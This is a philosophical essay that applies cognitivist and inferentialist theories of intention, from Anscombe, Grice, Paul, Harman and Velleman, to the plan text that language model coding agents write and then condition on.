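# Intentions as self-fulfilling predictions, and written plans that steer language models

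## How a written plan shapes what a language model does next

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and running the commands in its output. These agents often write what they will do before they do it. For example, a coding agent fixing a broken program might write, "I will run the tests first, then edit the configuration file," and then do both in that order.

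The agent's sentence reads like an expression of intention, and it also resembles an intention in how it can affect what happens next. Some philosophers, known as cognitivists about intention, hold that intending an action is at least partly believing that one will do it, and that this belief helps to make itself true. On this view, a programmer who has decided to run the tests expects to run them, and runs them partly because of that expectation. The agent's sentence can also help to bring about what it describes, because it joins the text from which the model computes its next output. But cognitivists developed their view for human beings, and extending it to plan text requires an argument. Plan text is the sentences that a model writes about what it will do next and that stay in the text it reads while acting. Much of the argument depends on fairly plain facts about how the model works.

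### From prompt to plan

All the text a model reads when it computes its next output is its context. The model handles this text in units called tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which the model GPT-4 reads as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called self-attention brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, so that the numbers for "it" can come to reflect which noun "it" stands for. At the end the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

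P(next token | all earlier tokens)

The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes a plan the same way. It produces "I", then "will", then "run", and each token changes the probabilities for everything after it. This dependence of the output on the text so far is called conditioning. Even an unfinished plan therefore affects what the model writes next.

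The command that runs the tests consists of tokens as well, so the same formula covers it. Write c for the context before the plan, p for a plan and a for an action. Before any plan exists, the probability of the action is an average over the plans that might get written:

P(a | c) = Σ P(p | c) × P(a | c, p), summed over the possible plans p

Once the context contains a particular plan, the probability of an action is P(a | c, p) rather than an average over possible plans. Suppose the prompt leaves a 60% chance of a plan that puts the tests first and a 40% chance of one that puts the edit first. Suppose also that the agent runs the tests first 95% of the time after the tests-first plan and 10% of the time after the edit-first plan. The chance that the agent runs the tests first is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%, before a plan is written, and 95% after the tests-first plan is written.

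The plan matters here because 95 and 10 are different. If both had been 61, the plan would have had no effect on the action. Conditioning guarantees only that the plan enters the computation, not that it makes much difference to the action. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the plan and watch what the agent does.

Because the split is 60 to 40, the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) do not determine which plan appears. How much the plan varies in practice depends partly on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the program always chooses the most probable token, and higher settings make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software problems, with ten runs per problem for each configuration,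 and looked for the first token at which two runs from the same prompt differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a model specially trained for coding, the median was token 5 at the default temperature.

Two runs can differ at the fifth token and still state the same plan in different words, so the outcomes are better evidence that the runs took different courses. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five. On more than a third of the problems, then, the same model with the same prompt sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

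Bjarnason and colleagues also compare two runs of one task in detail. The model had to add a method to a component of Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run's opening command searched a single file, while the second's searched a whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. A small difference in stated plans preceded a large difference in results, but this reading of two transcripts does not establish that the wording caused the difference in results.

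Both of those runs used temperature 0, so no random draw separated them. Small numerical differences, which can arise from rounding and from the way a server groups requests, presumably decided between two nearly tied options. At ordinary temperatures, the random draw decides. In both cases, writing the plan settles something that the prompt and weights had left open or very nearly open, and the model conditions everything it writes later on the result. A person's decision also settles something, but a person ordinarily decides for reasons. When the model samples, its reasons, if it has any, can at most explain why the options had probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and a random number generator outside the network picks between them.

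### What carries over from one step to the next

Nearly all current language models use the standard transformer design, which makes it unlikely that an agent writing a plan also forms a lasting inner resolve that the plan merely reports and that later produces the action. Millière and Buckner point out that a deployed model's weights stay frozen while it generates text, so writing a plan does not alter them.

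For each token, the program usually stores sets of numbers called keys and values, which self-attention uses when processing later tokens. The keys and values at any position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that position, so the program can recompute them from the text if someone deletes them. This store, called the KV cache, is therefore not a separate memory that could hold an intention independently of the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) presents a proof that the stored keys and values are redundant in this way. It also reports a test in which every model produced the same tokens when the cache was removed and everything was recomputed. The test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so random sampling could not affect the comparison. An engineer could therefore halt the agent right after "then edit the configuration file",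 copy the text to another machine with the same weights, and resume there with nothing lost.

Two runs with the same weights and the same text so far cannot differ in some hidden resolve (rounding aside), whereas two people can write the same to-do list while only one of them means it. The model's internal numbers may still encode a good deal that the written plan leaves out, such as which line of the file the edit will probably change. The random draw that picks each token leaves no trace beyond that token. If the agent has anything like a standing decision to run the tests first, the decision persists because the plan remains in the text.

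In an agent, the text has to last through many rounds of action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a prompt. The model's output contains either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run some command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bjarnason and colleagues write a whole run as one long string,

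C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ …

where C₁ is the initial prompt, each G is what the model generates, each R is what the environment returns, and ⊕ joins one piece of text to the next. In the running example, G₁ contains the plan and the command that runs the tests, R₁ is the list of passes and failures, and G₂ contains the edit. By the time the model generates G₂, the plan sits unaltered in G₁ with the test results after it.

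Those results may count against the plan. Suppose the tests show that the fault is in a different file. The context now contains both "then edit the configuration file" and good evidence that the edit is pointless, and the model's next output depends on both. Nothing in the basic loop forces the agent to carry on as planned. Codex has a built-in tool for keeping a task plan, "update_plan", but a call to it also goes into the context as text. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own plans in this unenforced form. On three of four benchmarks, fewer than half of the runs followed the declared steps in order.

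Codex mostly fits the principle that whatever carries over is recoverable from the text. Bolin explains that its requests are "fully stateless", so each one contains everything the model needs, and caching only saves repeated computation. But the user cannot read all of the context, because the model's reasoning from earlier steps returns in encrypted form. Also, when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. One of them is an opaque item that, Bolin writes, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation", though he does not explain what it contains. After such a replacement, the original plan can steer the agent only through whatever the shorter list preserves of it.

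### Two things called prediction

Engineers describe what a language model does as next-token prediction. A plan is a prediction in a different sense, in that it concerns the future. So although cognitivists take intentions to be predictions of a kind, the fact that models predict tokens doesn't show that a model that writes plans has intentions.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens. After "I will run the tests", it might give "first" a probability of 0.7, which is the probability that "first" is the next word. In training, the correct answer was the token that came next in an existing document. When the model generates new text, there is no correct answer until a token is sampled. The finished sentence, "I will run the tests first", is about the order of two events on a computer in the next few minutes, and those events can make it false.

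A language model can assign a high probability to a sentence even when the event it describes is unlikely. A model that continues a fictional sailor's diary may assign a high probability to the words "tomorrow I leave for Lisbon", but no one would take this for a forecast of a voyage. An agent could likewise be nearly certain of every token in "I will run the tests first" and still be unlikely to run them, if its training had favoured plans that mention tests more than it favoured running tests. The agent's nearest counterpart to the cognitivists' self-fulfilling prediction is the sentence in its context, not the probability it assigned to the words.

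Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, notes that "prediction" can mean either a claim someone utters about the future or a belief about the future, which may go unvoiced. The text of a plan fits the first sense. Whether anyone or anything holds a corresponding belief is disputed.

These facts about tokens do not seem to settle whether a language model can intend anything. Others conclude from them that a system which merely predicts tokens could not, a kind of inference that Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. They suggest that one might as well argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings. A low-level description of a system seems to rule out a capacity only if there is some further reason to think that a system of that description could not have it.

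### Intention and practical knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention. A programmer may have an intention for the future, such as to run the tests tomorrow. She may also be running them intentionally now, or running them with the further intention of finding a bug. Philosophers want to explain what these forms have in common. Most now treat intention for the future as a state of mind that explains the other two, though some hold that anyone who intends an action is already under way with it, however little they have done. The agent's "I will run the tests first" has the form of an intention for the future.

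Some first-person statements about the future express intentions, and others only make predictions. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses a decision, though the grammar is the same. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) looked at how a speaker would justify each statement, rather than resting a theory on the intuitive difference between them. A speaker who is asked why she is going to be sick will cite evidence, such as a wave of nausea. If she is asked why she is going to take a walk, she will say what makes a walk attractive, such as the need for fresh air, which is no evidence that she will take one. The same sentence can also be used in both ways. In Speaks's example, "I am going to fail this exam" is a prediction if the student's reason is that he has failed all the others, and an expression of intention if his reason is that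 he wants to annoy his parents.

If asked why it is going to run the tests, the coding agent will quite likely generate something like "to see which tests already fail". That is a reason for running the tests, not evidence that it will run them, so the agent's statement that it will run them seems to express an intention, like "I am going to take a walk", rather than an ordinary prediction, like "I am going to be sick". But the same token-by-token process produced the answer, and Anscombe required more than a reply of the right form. In her account, the question "Why?" does not apply to someone who did not know she was doing the thing.

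The knowledge Anscombe had in mind is what philosophers call practical knowledge. A person normally knows what she is doing intentionally without having to watch herself do it. As Anscombe puts it, "I can say what I am doing without looking to see". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she meant to exclude inference as well as observation in the narrow sense. The walker knows where she is headed through intending to go there, not by inferring it from her record on similar afternoons. Another of Anscombe's examples is a man who directs a project he cannot see. He knows what is being done because he is ordering it. Anscombe also asked how this can be knowledge if nobody carries out his orders.

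The coding agent is in some ways like that man. It produces its sentence before any test has run, and it need not consult a log of how often it has kept its plans. But doing without observation doesn't show that the agent knows what it will do. An alarm clock's setting comes before the ringing, helps cause it and matches it nearly every morning, yet nobody thinks the clock knows when it will ring. If plan text does steer the agent, and the agent nearly always does what it wrote, does it know what it will do in the way that a person with an intention does, or do its statements and behaviour only reliably match?

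## Grice and Paul: knowing what one will do by inference from one's intention

Inferentialism is the view that a person works out what she will do from evidence, just as she works out when a bus will arrive, and that her best evidence is her own intention. If this view is right, a coding agent that reads its own plan, and has a record of how often it keeps such plans, might know what it will do in much the same way a person does. The view goes back to the British philosopher H. P. Grice, who arrived at it while trying to escape a puzzle about intention and belief.

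### The concert and the charge of wishful thinking

Grice set out the puzzle in "Intention and Uncertainty", his 1971 lecture in the British Academy's *Philosophical Lectures*. He noticed that something is wrong with saying "I intend to do A, but I might not do it." He illustrates this with a short conversation, which Levy (2018) reprints in *Why Cognitivism?*. A man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend replies that he will enjoy it. "I may not be there," the man says, and the friend no longer understands him. It turns out that the police will question the man on Tuesday afternoon, and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend protests that the man should have said at the start that he intended to go if he was not in prison, or that he aimed to go.

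The friend's confusion makes sense if intending to go includes believing that one will go. The way people usually announce an intention also suggests this, since "I am going to the concert" looks like a plain statement about what the speaker will do on Tuesday.

But then it is hard to see what evidence supports the belief. Suppose that on Monday a woman is choosing between Tuesday's concert and an evening at home. She doesn't yet have good evidence that she will go, and if she did, she would have little left to decide. If deciding to go consists partly in coming to believe that she will go, then when she decides, she forms that belief because she likes the idea of going, without first gaining any evidence for it. If someone came to believe in the same way that her wedding day would be sunny, that would be wishful thinking. Grice wrote that this view makes a decision "a case of licensed wishful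 thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention*).

Many cognitivists reply that beliefs about one's own future actions do not need prior evidence, meaning evidence that one has before forming the belief. Grice thought that they do. His way out was to find something in the woman's mind that comes before the belief and can serve as evidence for it. He called it willing. Willing to go to the concert contains no belief that one will go, so she needs no evidence about Tuesday in order to do it. But once she wills it, her willing is a fact about her, and she can reason from it:

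1. I will that I go to the concert (in Grice's sense of "will").
2. I am able to get there, and nothing is likely to stop me.
3. So I shall go.

Her belief now rests on evidence that existed before it. Grice still used "intend" to cover both the willing and the belief that follows from it, which explains the concert example. The man with the police appointment wills to go to the concert, but he cannot add the second premise, so "I intend to go" is too strong a claim for him to make.

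On accounts of this type, a person believes that she will act because she wants to. *Intention* objects that this belief plays no part in producing the action, since her desire moves her to act and she merely believes that it will. Cognitivists find this unsatisfying because they want the belief to help explain the action. I think Grice could accept it, because a belief that doesn't help produce the action is an ordinary prediction and raises no special problem about evidence.

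### Paul's version

The philosopher Sarah Paul developed the idea in "How We Know What We're Doing" (2009). She removed belief from intention altogether and used the inference to explain how people know what they are doing now, as well as what they will do later. She takes Anscombe's observations seriously, and in an interview, 3:16 AM's *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*, she imagines asking someone who is standing on your foot what he thinks he is doing. If he looks down and says he now sees that he is standing on it, he was not doing so intentionally, because if he had been, he would have known without looking.

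Paul's explanation is that he would have known from his intention. For a woman walking to the pharmacy, the inference runs roughly like this:

1. I intend to go to the pharmacy.
2. I know the way, and nothing is likely to stop me.
3. I rarely forget such errands or change my mind about them.
4. So I am on my way to the pharmacy, and I will get there.

She can reach this conclusion without watching her feet. She ordinarily knows her own intention without studying her behaviour, and she knows the other two premises from experience of earlier walks. Paul can therefore agree with Anscombe that the woman knows what she is doing without observing it, though Anscombe meant to rule out inference as well.

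The walker also doesn't have to run through the steps consciously. Someone who hears a key in the door at six o'clock believes at once that her husband is home. Her belief still depends on the sound and on what she knows of his habits, and she would drop it if she remembered that he was abroad. The walker's belief that she will get to the pharmacy depends on her premises in the same way, so she stops believing it if she hears that the only bridge there has closed.

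The view explains well how people can intend to do something without being sure they will do it. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If he succeeds, he seems to have made ten copies intentionally, even though he did not believe he was making them. On Paul's view, the man has the intention but lacks the premise about his abilities, so he cannot infer that he is making ten copies. MIT seminar notes on self-knowledge (2015) record a related point from her dispute with Kieran Setiya and Alex Byrne, that people are most likely to say "I intend to" just when they would not say "I am going to". This is to be expected if speakers use "I intend to" to give a listener the first premise when they cannot vouch for the conclusion.

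One can separate intention from belief without accepting that people infer the belief from the intention. Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that anyone who intends to act believes that she will, but that the belief is neither part of the intention nor inferred. Paul had already named this position and remarked that it had no prominent defenders.

### The dispute over "I intend to, but I might not"

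If intentions contain no belief, the friend's confusion about the concert needs another explanation. Levy finds one in Grice's work on conversation. Speakers often suggest things their words do not strictly imply, and Grice's test for this was whether the speaker can take the suggestion back without contradiction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker whose words suggest doubt about whether she sees something red can add that she doesn't mean to imply any. Levy proposes that announcing an intention likewise only suggests that the speaker believes she will succeed. His example, "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it", does not sound contradictory.

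Levy also tests cognitivism with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" is as absurd to think as it is to say. If intending included believing, then intending to do something without believing that one will do it should also be an absurd state of mind, but it does not seem to be. Michael Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on her way home but knows that she is forgetful and may ride straight past once she starts pedalling. A cognitivist may answer that she intends only to try to stop. Levy quotes Richard Holton's reply that the bookstore is not under siege, and adds that if she may forget to stop, she may equally forget to try. Levy claims only that such cases can be read as ones in which she intends to stop without believing that she will, not that they refute cognitivism.

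The concert conversation itself seems to me to fit Levy's proposal rather well, or at any rate it does not count against it.

The friend tells the man what he should have said, which is how people complain about a misleading remark. He does not accuse the man of having no intention to go.

In *Uncertainty and Intention*, Lennertz (2023) looks at how people announce plans they are unsure of. On a free Sunday, someone who has run out of eggs tells her roommate, "I will go to the store today." On a busy Friday she says, "I will probably go to the store today." On Friday she expresses confidence, but "probably" suggests that she does not fully believe she will go. She still seems to express an intention. If she needed her car for the trip but lent it to a friend for the whole day, her roommate would have grounds to object, just as on Sunday. Lennertz thinks she has either an ordinary intention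 without the belief or a partial intention that does not commit her to going, and he leaves the choice open. A cognitivist could accept the second option and pair the partial intention with a partial belief.

His account of the Sunday sentence is a stronger objection to the linguistic argument. The words "I will go to the store" directly express a belief, and the roommate infers the intention by asking why she would believe it, knowing that she wants eggs and that going is up to her. A habitual sleepwalker about to take a nap could use the same words to predict where she will end up, without expressing any intention. So "I will go, but I might not" sounds wrong because the speaker states something and then doubts it, whether or not intention involves belief. This does not explain the concert case, where the man said "I intend to" and not "I will", so Levy's proposal is still needed there.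 Together, Levy and Lennertz show that Grice's data can be explained without making belief part of intention, which the charge of wishful thinking depends on.

### The agent as a spectator

The usual objection to inferentialism is that it treats a person as an observer of her own will. A friend who knows that the woman intends to go to the pharmacy, and that she is reliable, can also conclude that she will go. If the woman knows it in the same way, she seems to be predicting her own behaviour from the outside.

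*Alienation or Regress* (2020), a paper on whether agents know their own actions by inference, concludes that views like Paul's either leave agents alienated from their actions or run into a vicious regress. The regress might start because drawing an inference is arguably something a person does. If she knows what she is doing only by inference, she needs a further inference to know that she is drawing the first one, another to know that she is drawing the second, and so on.

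Paul can answer the charge of alienation by explaining where the first premise comes from. The woman formed her intention by considering reasons for going to the pharmacy, and she can give it up by reconsidering them, whereas her friend can only take note of it. She exercises her agency by forming and keeping the intention, and uses the inference only to learn what will come of it. This seems a good answer to the worry that she merely observes her own actions. It is a weaker account of what her knowledge is like, since she and her friend still reach the conclusion by the same reasoning.

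Holmen (2017) objects that Paul's theory cannot explain why an agent's knowledge appears to her as it does, and that the inference is too weak to give her knowledge. The second objection is weaker for future actions. Someone who nearly always runs her errands has strong evidence that she will run this one, but someone giving up smoking for the sixth time has weak evidence and probably should not claim to know that she will quit. Levy doubts that people have any special knowledge of their future actions, and inferentialism does not require it.

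### The coding agent's inference

Grice and Paul wrote about people, so applying their view to a language model is a further step. The coding agent's version of the inference might be:

1. My context contains my sentence "I will run the tests first, then edit the configuration file."
2. So I intend to run the tests first.
3. The command line works, and the project has tests.
4. In 95 of my last 100 runs with a plan like this, I ran the tests first.
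5. So I will very probably run the tests first.

The agent remembers nothing of its other runs, so it has no record to support the fourth premise unless someone puts one into its context. That record may also be worse than 95 in 100. If it were like those Oota and colleagues found on most of their benchmarks, the agent could not infer that it would carry out its whole plan as written.

A more serious difficulty is that the second premise is unnecessary. The conclusion can be inferred from the sentence and the record alone, just as one can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting and its past performance. Predicting what a person will do from what she says, however, does depend on her intention. If the woman lied about going to the pharmacy, her words would be poor evidence that she would go, because they support that prediction only by being evidence that she intends to go.

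One thing that could make the second premise true is a tendency the model already had before it wrote the plan. But in the earlier example, writing the sentence raised the chance that the model would run the tests first from 61% to 95%, so the sentence did not report an existing 95% tendency. With a different prompt, the chance might have been 95% from the start, and a plan with the same words could then have reported it.

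Another candidate is the agent's tendency to act as planned once the plan is in the context. This tendency has some of what Grice wanted from willing, since it comes before the action, helps to produce it, and need not contain any belief. But an alarm clock that someone has set also has a tendency to ring. Paul's answer to the spectator objection relied on the fact that the woman had formed her intention for reasons and could reconsider it. A 95% tendency does not by itself show that the agent has formed an intention for reasons or can reconsider one.

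One might instead treat the written plan as the intention itself, since it lasts from step to step and guides what comes later. The agent would then learn what it intends by reading, like a woman who finds "pharmacy" on her shopping list and concludes that she must have meant to go there. This is a good way to find out what one intends, but it isn't how people usually know.

An engineer with the transcript and the same record can draw the same inference, with "the agent" in place of "I". Encryption may hide some of the agent's reasoning from her, as it does from users of Codex, but she could read it with the key. The model might still predict itself better than she can by drawing on internal numbers that she has not examined, and only experiments can show whether it does. On the premises written out above, the agent has no advantage over her. If it has beliefs at all, inferentialism allows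 it to know what it will do, but only in the way that any well-informed reader of its context could.

It is also unclear whether the agent draws the inference. It can go straight from the plan to the command without stating what it will do. Paul's inferences need not be conscious, so the agent may still draw one that doesn't appear in the text. One could test this by changing the record from 95 in 100 to 40 in 100 and seeing whether the agent becomes less confident when someone asks what it will do next. But the agent also conditions its actions on that record, and reading that it usually abandons its plans might make it more likely to abandon this one. Writing "so I will run the tests first" might have the opposite effect. The engineer can write either sentence in her own notebook without changing what the agent does.

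## Harman and Velleman: an intention is a belief that makes itself true

A prediction about what the agent will do can change what it does if the prediction is in the agent's own context, but not if it is in the engineer's notebook. Inferentialism gives this difference little importance, but it is central to the American philosophers Gilbert Harman and J. David Velleman's accounts of intention. They hold that someone who decides to run the tests thereby comes to believe that she will, and that this state of mind then leads her to do it.

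Weak cognitivists about intention say that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, while strong cognitivists say that the intention is itself such a belief. Grice was a weak cognitivist, since he combined the belief with a separate act of willing. Velleman is a strong cognitivist, and Harman starts from the weak form and ends close to the strong one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone thinks intending is nothing more than believing something. Even strong cognitivists require the belief to have a certain origin or effect, and most of the debate is about these requirements.

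### What Harman's self-reference is for

Harman's "Practical Reasoning" (1976; edited reprint in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, 1999) begins with the claim that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Albert seems to be a counterexample, because he intends to be in Rome next summer but admits that he might change his mind. Harman replies that one must describe the intention and the belief equally carefully. If Albert's admission means that he doesn't flatly believe he will be in Rome, then he doesn't flatly intend to be there either. He intends to be there unless something gives him a reason to change his plans.

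A harder case is a sniper who fires at a distant soldier, knowing that he will probably miss. If he hits, people say he killed the soldier intentionally, although he never believed that he would. Harman accepts this but denies that the sniper flatly intended to kill the soldier. Harman argues that people call the killing intentional because there is a reason not to kill, and that no one would say the sniper hit a bull's-eye intentionally if he had made the same lucky shot at a target. His explanation seems right about the bull's-eye but fits Davidson's carbon copies less well. There is no reason not to make ten copies, yet many people would still say the man made them intentionally.

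Harman then asks what could make the belief reasonable. Judy is going to a party and decides to take a cab. She can't reasonably believe that she will take one whether or not she intends to, because without the intention she would walk to the subway. Her belief is reasonable only if she also believes that her intention will get her into the cab. So Harman concludes that the intention refers to itself. Its content is roughly:

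*Because of this very intention, I will take a cab.*

This is his answer to the charge of wishful thinking. Judy had no good evidence on the matter before she decided, but once she decides, her decision is evidence. (If she decides to stay at home, she would probably have stayed there anyway. Harman says that her intention then works by stopping her from reopening the question.)

The self-reference also explains why someone can get what they wanted without doing what they intended. Mabel intends to drive to Ted's house and kill him. As she backs out of her driveway, she runs over Ted, who happens to be passing, without seeing him. She has killed him, as she wanted to, but not intentionally. Even if she had planned to lure him to that driveway and run him over there, killing him by accident would not have been intentional. According to Harman, her intention included a plan for how that intention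 would lead to Ted's death, and his death did not come about that way. A desire includes no such plan, so Mabel's desire was satisfied even though her intention was not.

Young children are a difficulty, since they seem to intend things before they have any concept of an intention. Harman answers that people can have intentions that refer to themselves without a good theory of intention or the word "intend".

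### The insomniac and the sniper

Some predictions that are not intentions also refer to themselves, as Harman shows with an example he credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit. An insomniac is convinced that he will stay awake. The conviction keeps him awake, and he knows that it does. So he believes that he will stay awake because of this very belief, which has the same form that Harman gave to intentions. But he wants to sleep and does not intend to stay awake.

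Someone who intends to stay awake because she has an essay to finish also believes that she will stay awake, but Harman says that she reached this belief by practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to intend and takes account of what one wants. The insomniac reached his by theoretical reasoning, which concerns what to believe. Harman therefore proposes that an intention is a conclusion, reached by practical reasoning, that this very conclusion guarantees that something will happen.

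The guarantee is meant to exclude beliefs that people adopt because holding them is beneficial. Pascal argued that believing in God is to our advantage. Even if he could have adopted that belief at will, it would not have been an intention that God exist, because he did not think God's existence depended on whether he believed in it.

This proposal seems to imply that people intend every result they foresee. The sniper knows that his shot will heat the barrel of his gun and alert the enemy. He doesn't intend either result, but he expects both to follow from the conclusion of his practical reasoning. Harman's solution is that the sniper draws two conclusions:

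1. This conclusion will lead me to try to kill the soldier by pulling the trigger and shooting at him. (practical)
2. Because that conclusion will lead me to shoot, it will lead me to alert the enemy and heat the barrel. (theoretical)

Only the practical conclusion refers to itself, so only what it mentions is intended. To stop the sniper from including everything he foresees in that conclusion, Harman adds a "minimality requirement" that forbids using practical reasoning to reach a conclusion that theoretical reasoning alone can reach. But the sniper might then predict that he will decide to shoot, which would make his shooting something he merely foresees. So Harman adds a second rule against predicting a decision that one could make now instead. He finds both rules plausible in themselves, but his main argument for them is that his theory cannot otherwise separate what people intend from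 what they merely foresee. Anyone who doubts the theory will suspect that he chose the rules to get the answers he wanted.

Requiring that the belief come from practical reasoning may also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people seem able to intend things spontaneously, for no particular reason, as when someone starts to whistle. In 1986 Harman defined intention by what the belief does rather than where it comes from. He described an intention as a belief about one's action that can guide and motivate the action through practical thought.

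### Velleman's definition

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman defined an intention as an expectation that meets three conditions:

1. It fulfils itself, which means that having it helps to make it true.
2. A desire for its fulfilment motivates it.
3. It represents itself as an expectation of this kind.

In the teaching notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) uses the insomniac to explain why the definition mentions desire. The insomniac's expectation that he will stay awake fulfils itself, and he knows that it does, but it doesn't come from a desire to stay awake. If it did, Holton says, it would be much more plausible that he intended to stay awake.

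Clark argues against strong cognitivism with an example from Sarah Paul. Anna considers what her love affair is doing to her children and her reputation, and decides to end it. Anyone who knew her feelings well could tell that she won't even try. Clark argues that Anna doesn't intend to end the affair but does believe she will, since she will turn out to have been wrong about what she would do. The example shows that believing one will do something isn't enough for intending it. It is a weaker objection to Velleman, because Anna's belief has no tendency to make itself true and so isn't an intention by his definition either.

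Clark has another objection, which the definition does not answer. If someone intends to sleep in the parlour but ends up in the attic, no one says that her intention was false, although a belief that she would sleep in the parlour would have been. This is a reason to deny that the intention is a belief, but it is consistent with Clark's own view that every intention comes with a belief that is not part of it.

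### The order to the waiter

Evidence ordinarily allows at most one of two incompatible predictions, but Velleman thought that predictions that make themselves true are an exception. In his example, a customer ordering lunch tells the waiter, "I'll have the salad." Her sentence has the form of a prediction, and it comes true because she says it. If she had said "I'll have the soup", that would have come true instead. As Velleman writes, "you'll have whatever you say" (quoted in Long's 1992 review of *Practical Reflection*). He calls this epistemic freedom. The customer is entitled to predict either dish because she will have whichever one she predicts.

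Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that this freedom is compatible with determinism. The future is causally open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world leave it unsettled. It is epistemically open if they do not dictate one correct description of it, so that the customer could give any of several descriptions and be right. Even if the state of her brain already settles that she will order the salad, she would have had soup if she had predicted soup. Long reports that Velleman allows her to predict the soup even when she has conclusive evidence that her motives will lead her to the salad. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that Joyce and Levi use the idea for a different purpose. They want to determine which options are rationally available to a person, whereas Velleman wants to explain why her options seem open to her while she deliberates.

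Long objects that when the customer speaks, she both gives an instruction and makes a prediction that relies on it. The waiter brings the salad because she ordered it, not because she predicted it. Long argues that if intentions work like orders, they must contain, besides the belief, something that comes before it and supports it. That would bring back something much like Grice's willing. Long separately denies that such expectations amount to knowledge.

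According to Holton's notes, Rae Langton questions whether anyone could form a belief in this way. If a closed box contained a card that had whatever colour you believed it to have, you could believe that it was blue, or green, and you would be right. But it is hard to see how you would come to believe either, since nothing favours one colour. The customer at lunch, by contrast, wants the salad. The card example shows that epistemic freedom only permits a belief, and that something else, such as a desire, has to select one.

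### Why expecting to act would make anyone act

A desire for salad doesn't explain why expecting to have salad should help move someone to have it. In *Practical Reflection*, Velleman answers that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. They can satisfy it by watching what they do and forming beliefs to match, or by first forming a belief about what they will do and then doing it. Velleman thinks that people mostly rely on the second way. He writes that this desire disposes you to "undertake only those actions which you're aware of expecting yourself to perform".

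Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why she came will often stop. She could fill the kettle or open the fridge, but she does neither until she has some idea of what she is doing. If she remembers that she came to make tea, she can make it and know what she is doing. Her desire for tea explains why she expects to make tea and not soup, and her desire for self-knowledge adds to her motivation to make it. Velleman explains in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* that an agent wants, in the first instance, to know what he is doing at the moment. The agent gets that knowledge mainly by predicting what he is about to do.

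Few people would say that they make tea partly to know what they are doing. Velleman later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with a sub-personal aim, which belongs to a mechanism in the person and which she need not want or notice. Her eyes keep things in focus in a similar way, without her wishing them to. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he argues that action has a constitutive aim, which determines whether something succeeds as an action, whatever else the person is after. Replacing the desire with an aim changes only the general motive. A person who intends to make tea still differs from the insomniac in wanting what she expects.

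Velleman (2000) looked to experimental psychology for support in *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, which opens with Prescott Lecky, a psychologist who proposed to explain all psychological phenomena by a need for self-consistency. Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith ran a well-known experiment on this need in 1962. They gave students false scores on a test of judging people from photographs, so that some came to expect to do badly. When these students then received a high score and a chance to redo that part of the test, they changed more of their answers than students who had expected to do well and had done so. They seemed to be lowering their performance to match their expectations. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results.

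Velleman calls the psychological evidence indirect, because it mostly comes from situations where an experimenter has put the motive under strain. Relying on the photograph experiment raises a further problem, because the students presumably did not want to do badly and so did not intend to. If the result is sound, it supports a drive to fulfil one's expectations, including those that are not intentions.

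### The promiscuity problem

Michael Bratman raised an objection to Velleman that he called the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general drive to do what they expect to do, the drive should apply to all their expectations about themselves. Someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should feel drawn to do so. But a person who expects to trip tries to avoid it, for example by holding the rail.

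The desire condition explains why expecting to trip is not an intention to trip. But Bratman's objection is about which expectations move people, and a drive to conform to expectations would seem to operate whether or not a desire produced them. Long makes the related point that people often act to live up to a particular belief about themselves because of its content. For example, someone may give because she thinks of herself as generous. But it doesn't follow that such beliefs move people whatever their content.

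A defender of Velleman could reply that the person on the stairs wants to avoid a fall much more than she wants to know what she is doing. This explains why she doesn't trip, but the theory still predicts a slight pull towards tripping, and most people notice none. A better reply is that she can satisfy the drive to know what she is doing by changing her expectation. Once she takes hold of the rail, she expects to get down safely, so she can know what she is doing without falling. If someone can't change her expectation because she has mispronounced a word a hundred times, habit alone can explain her next mistake.

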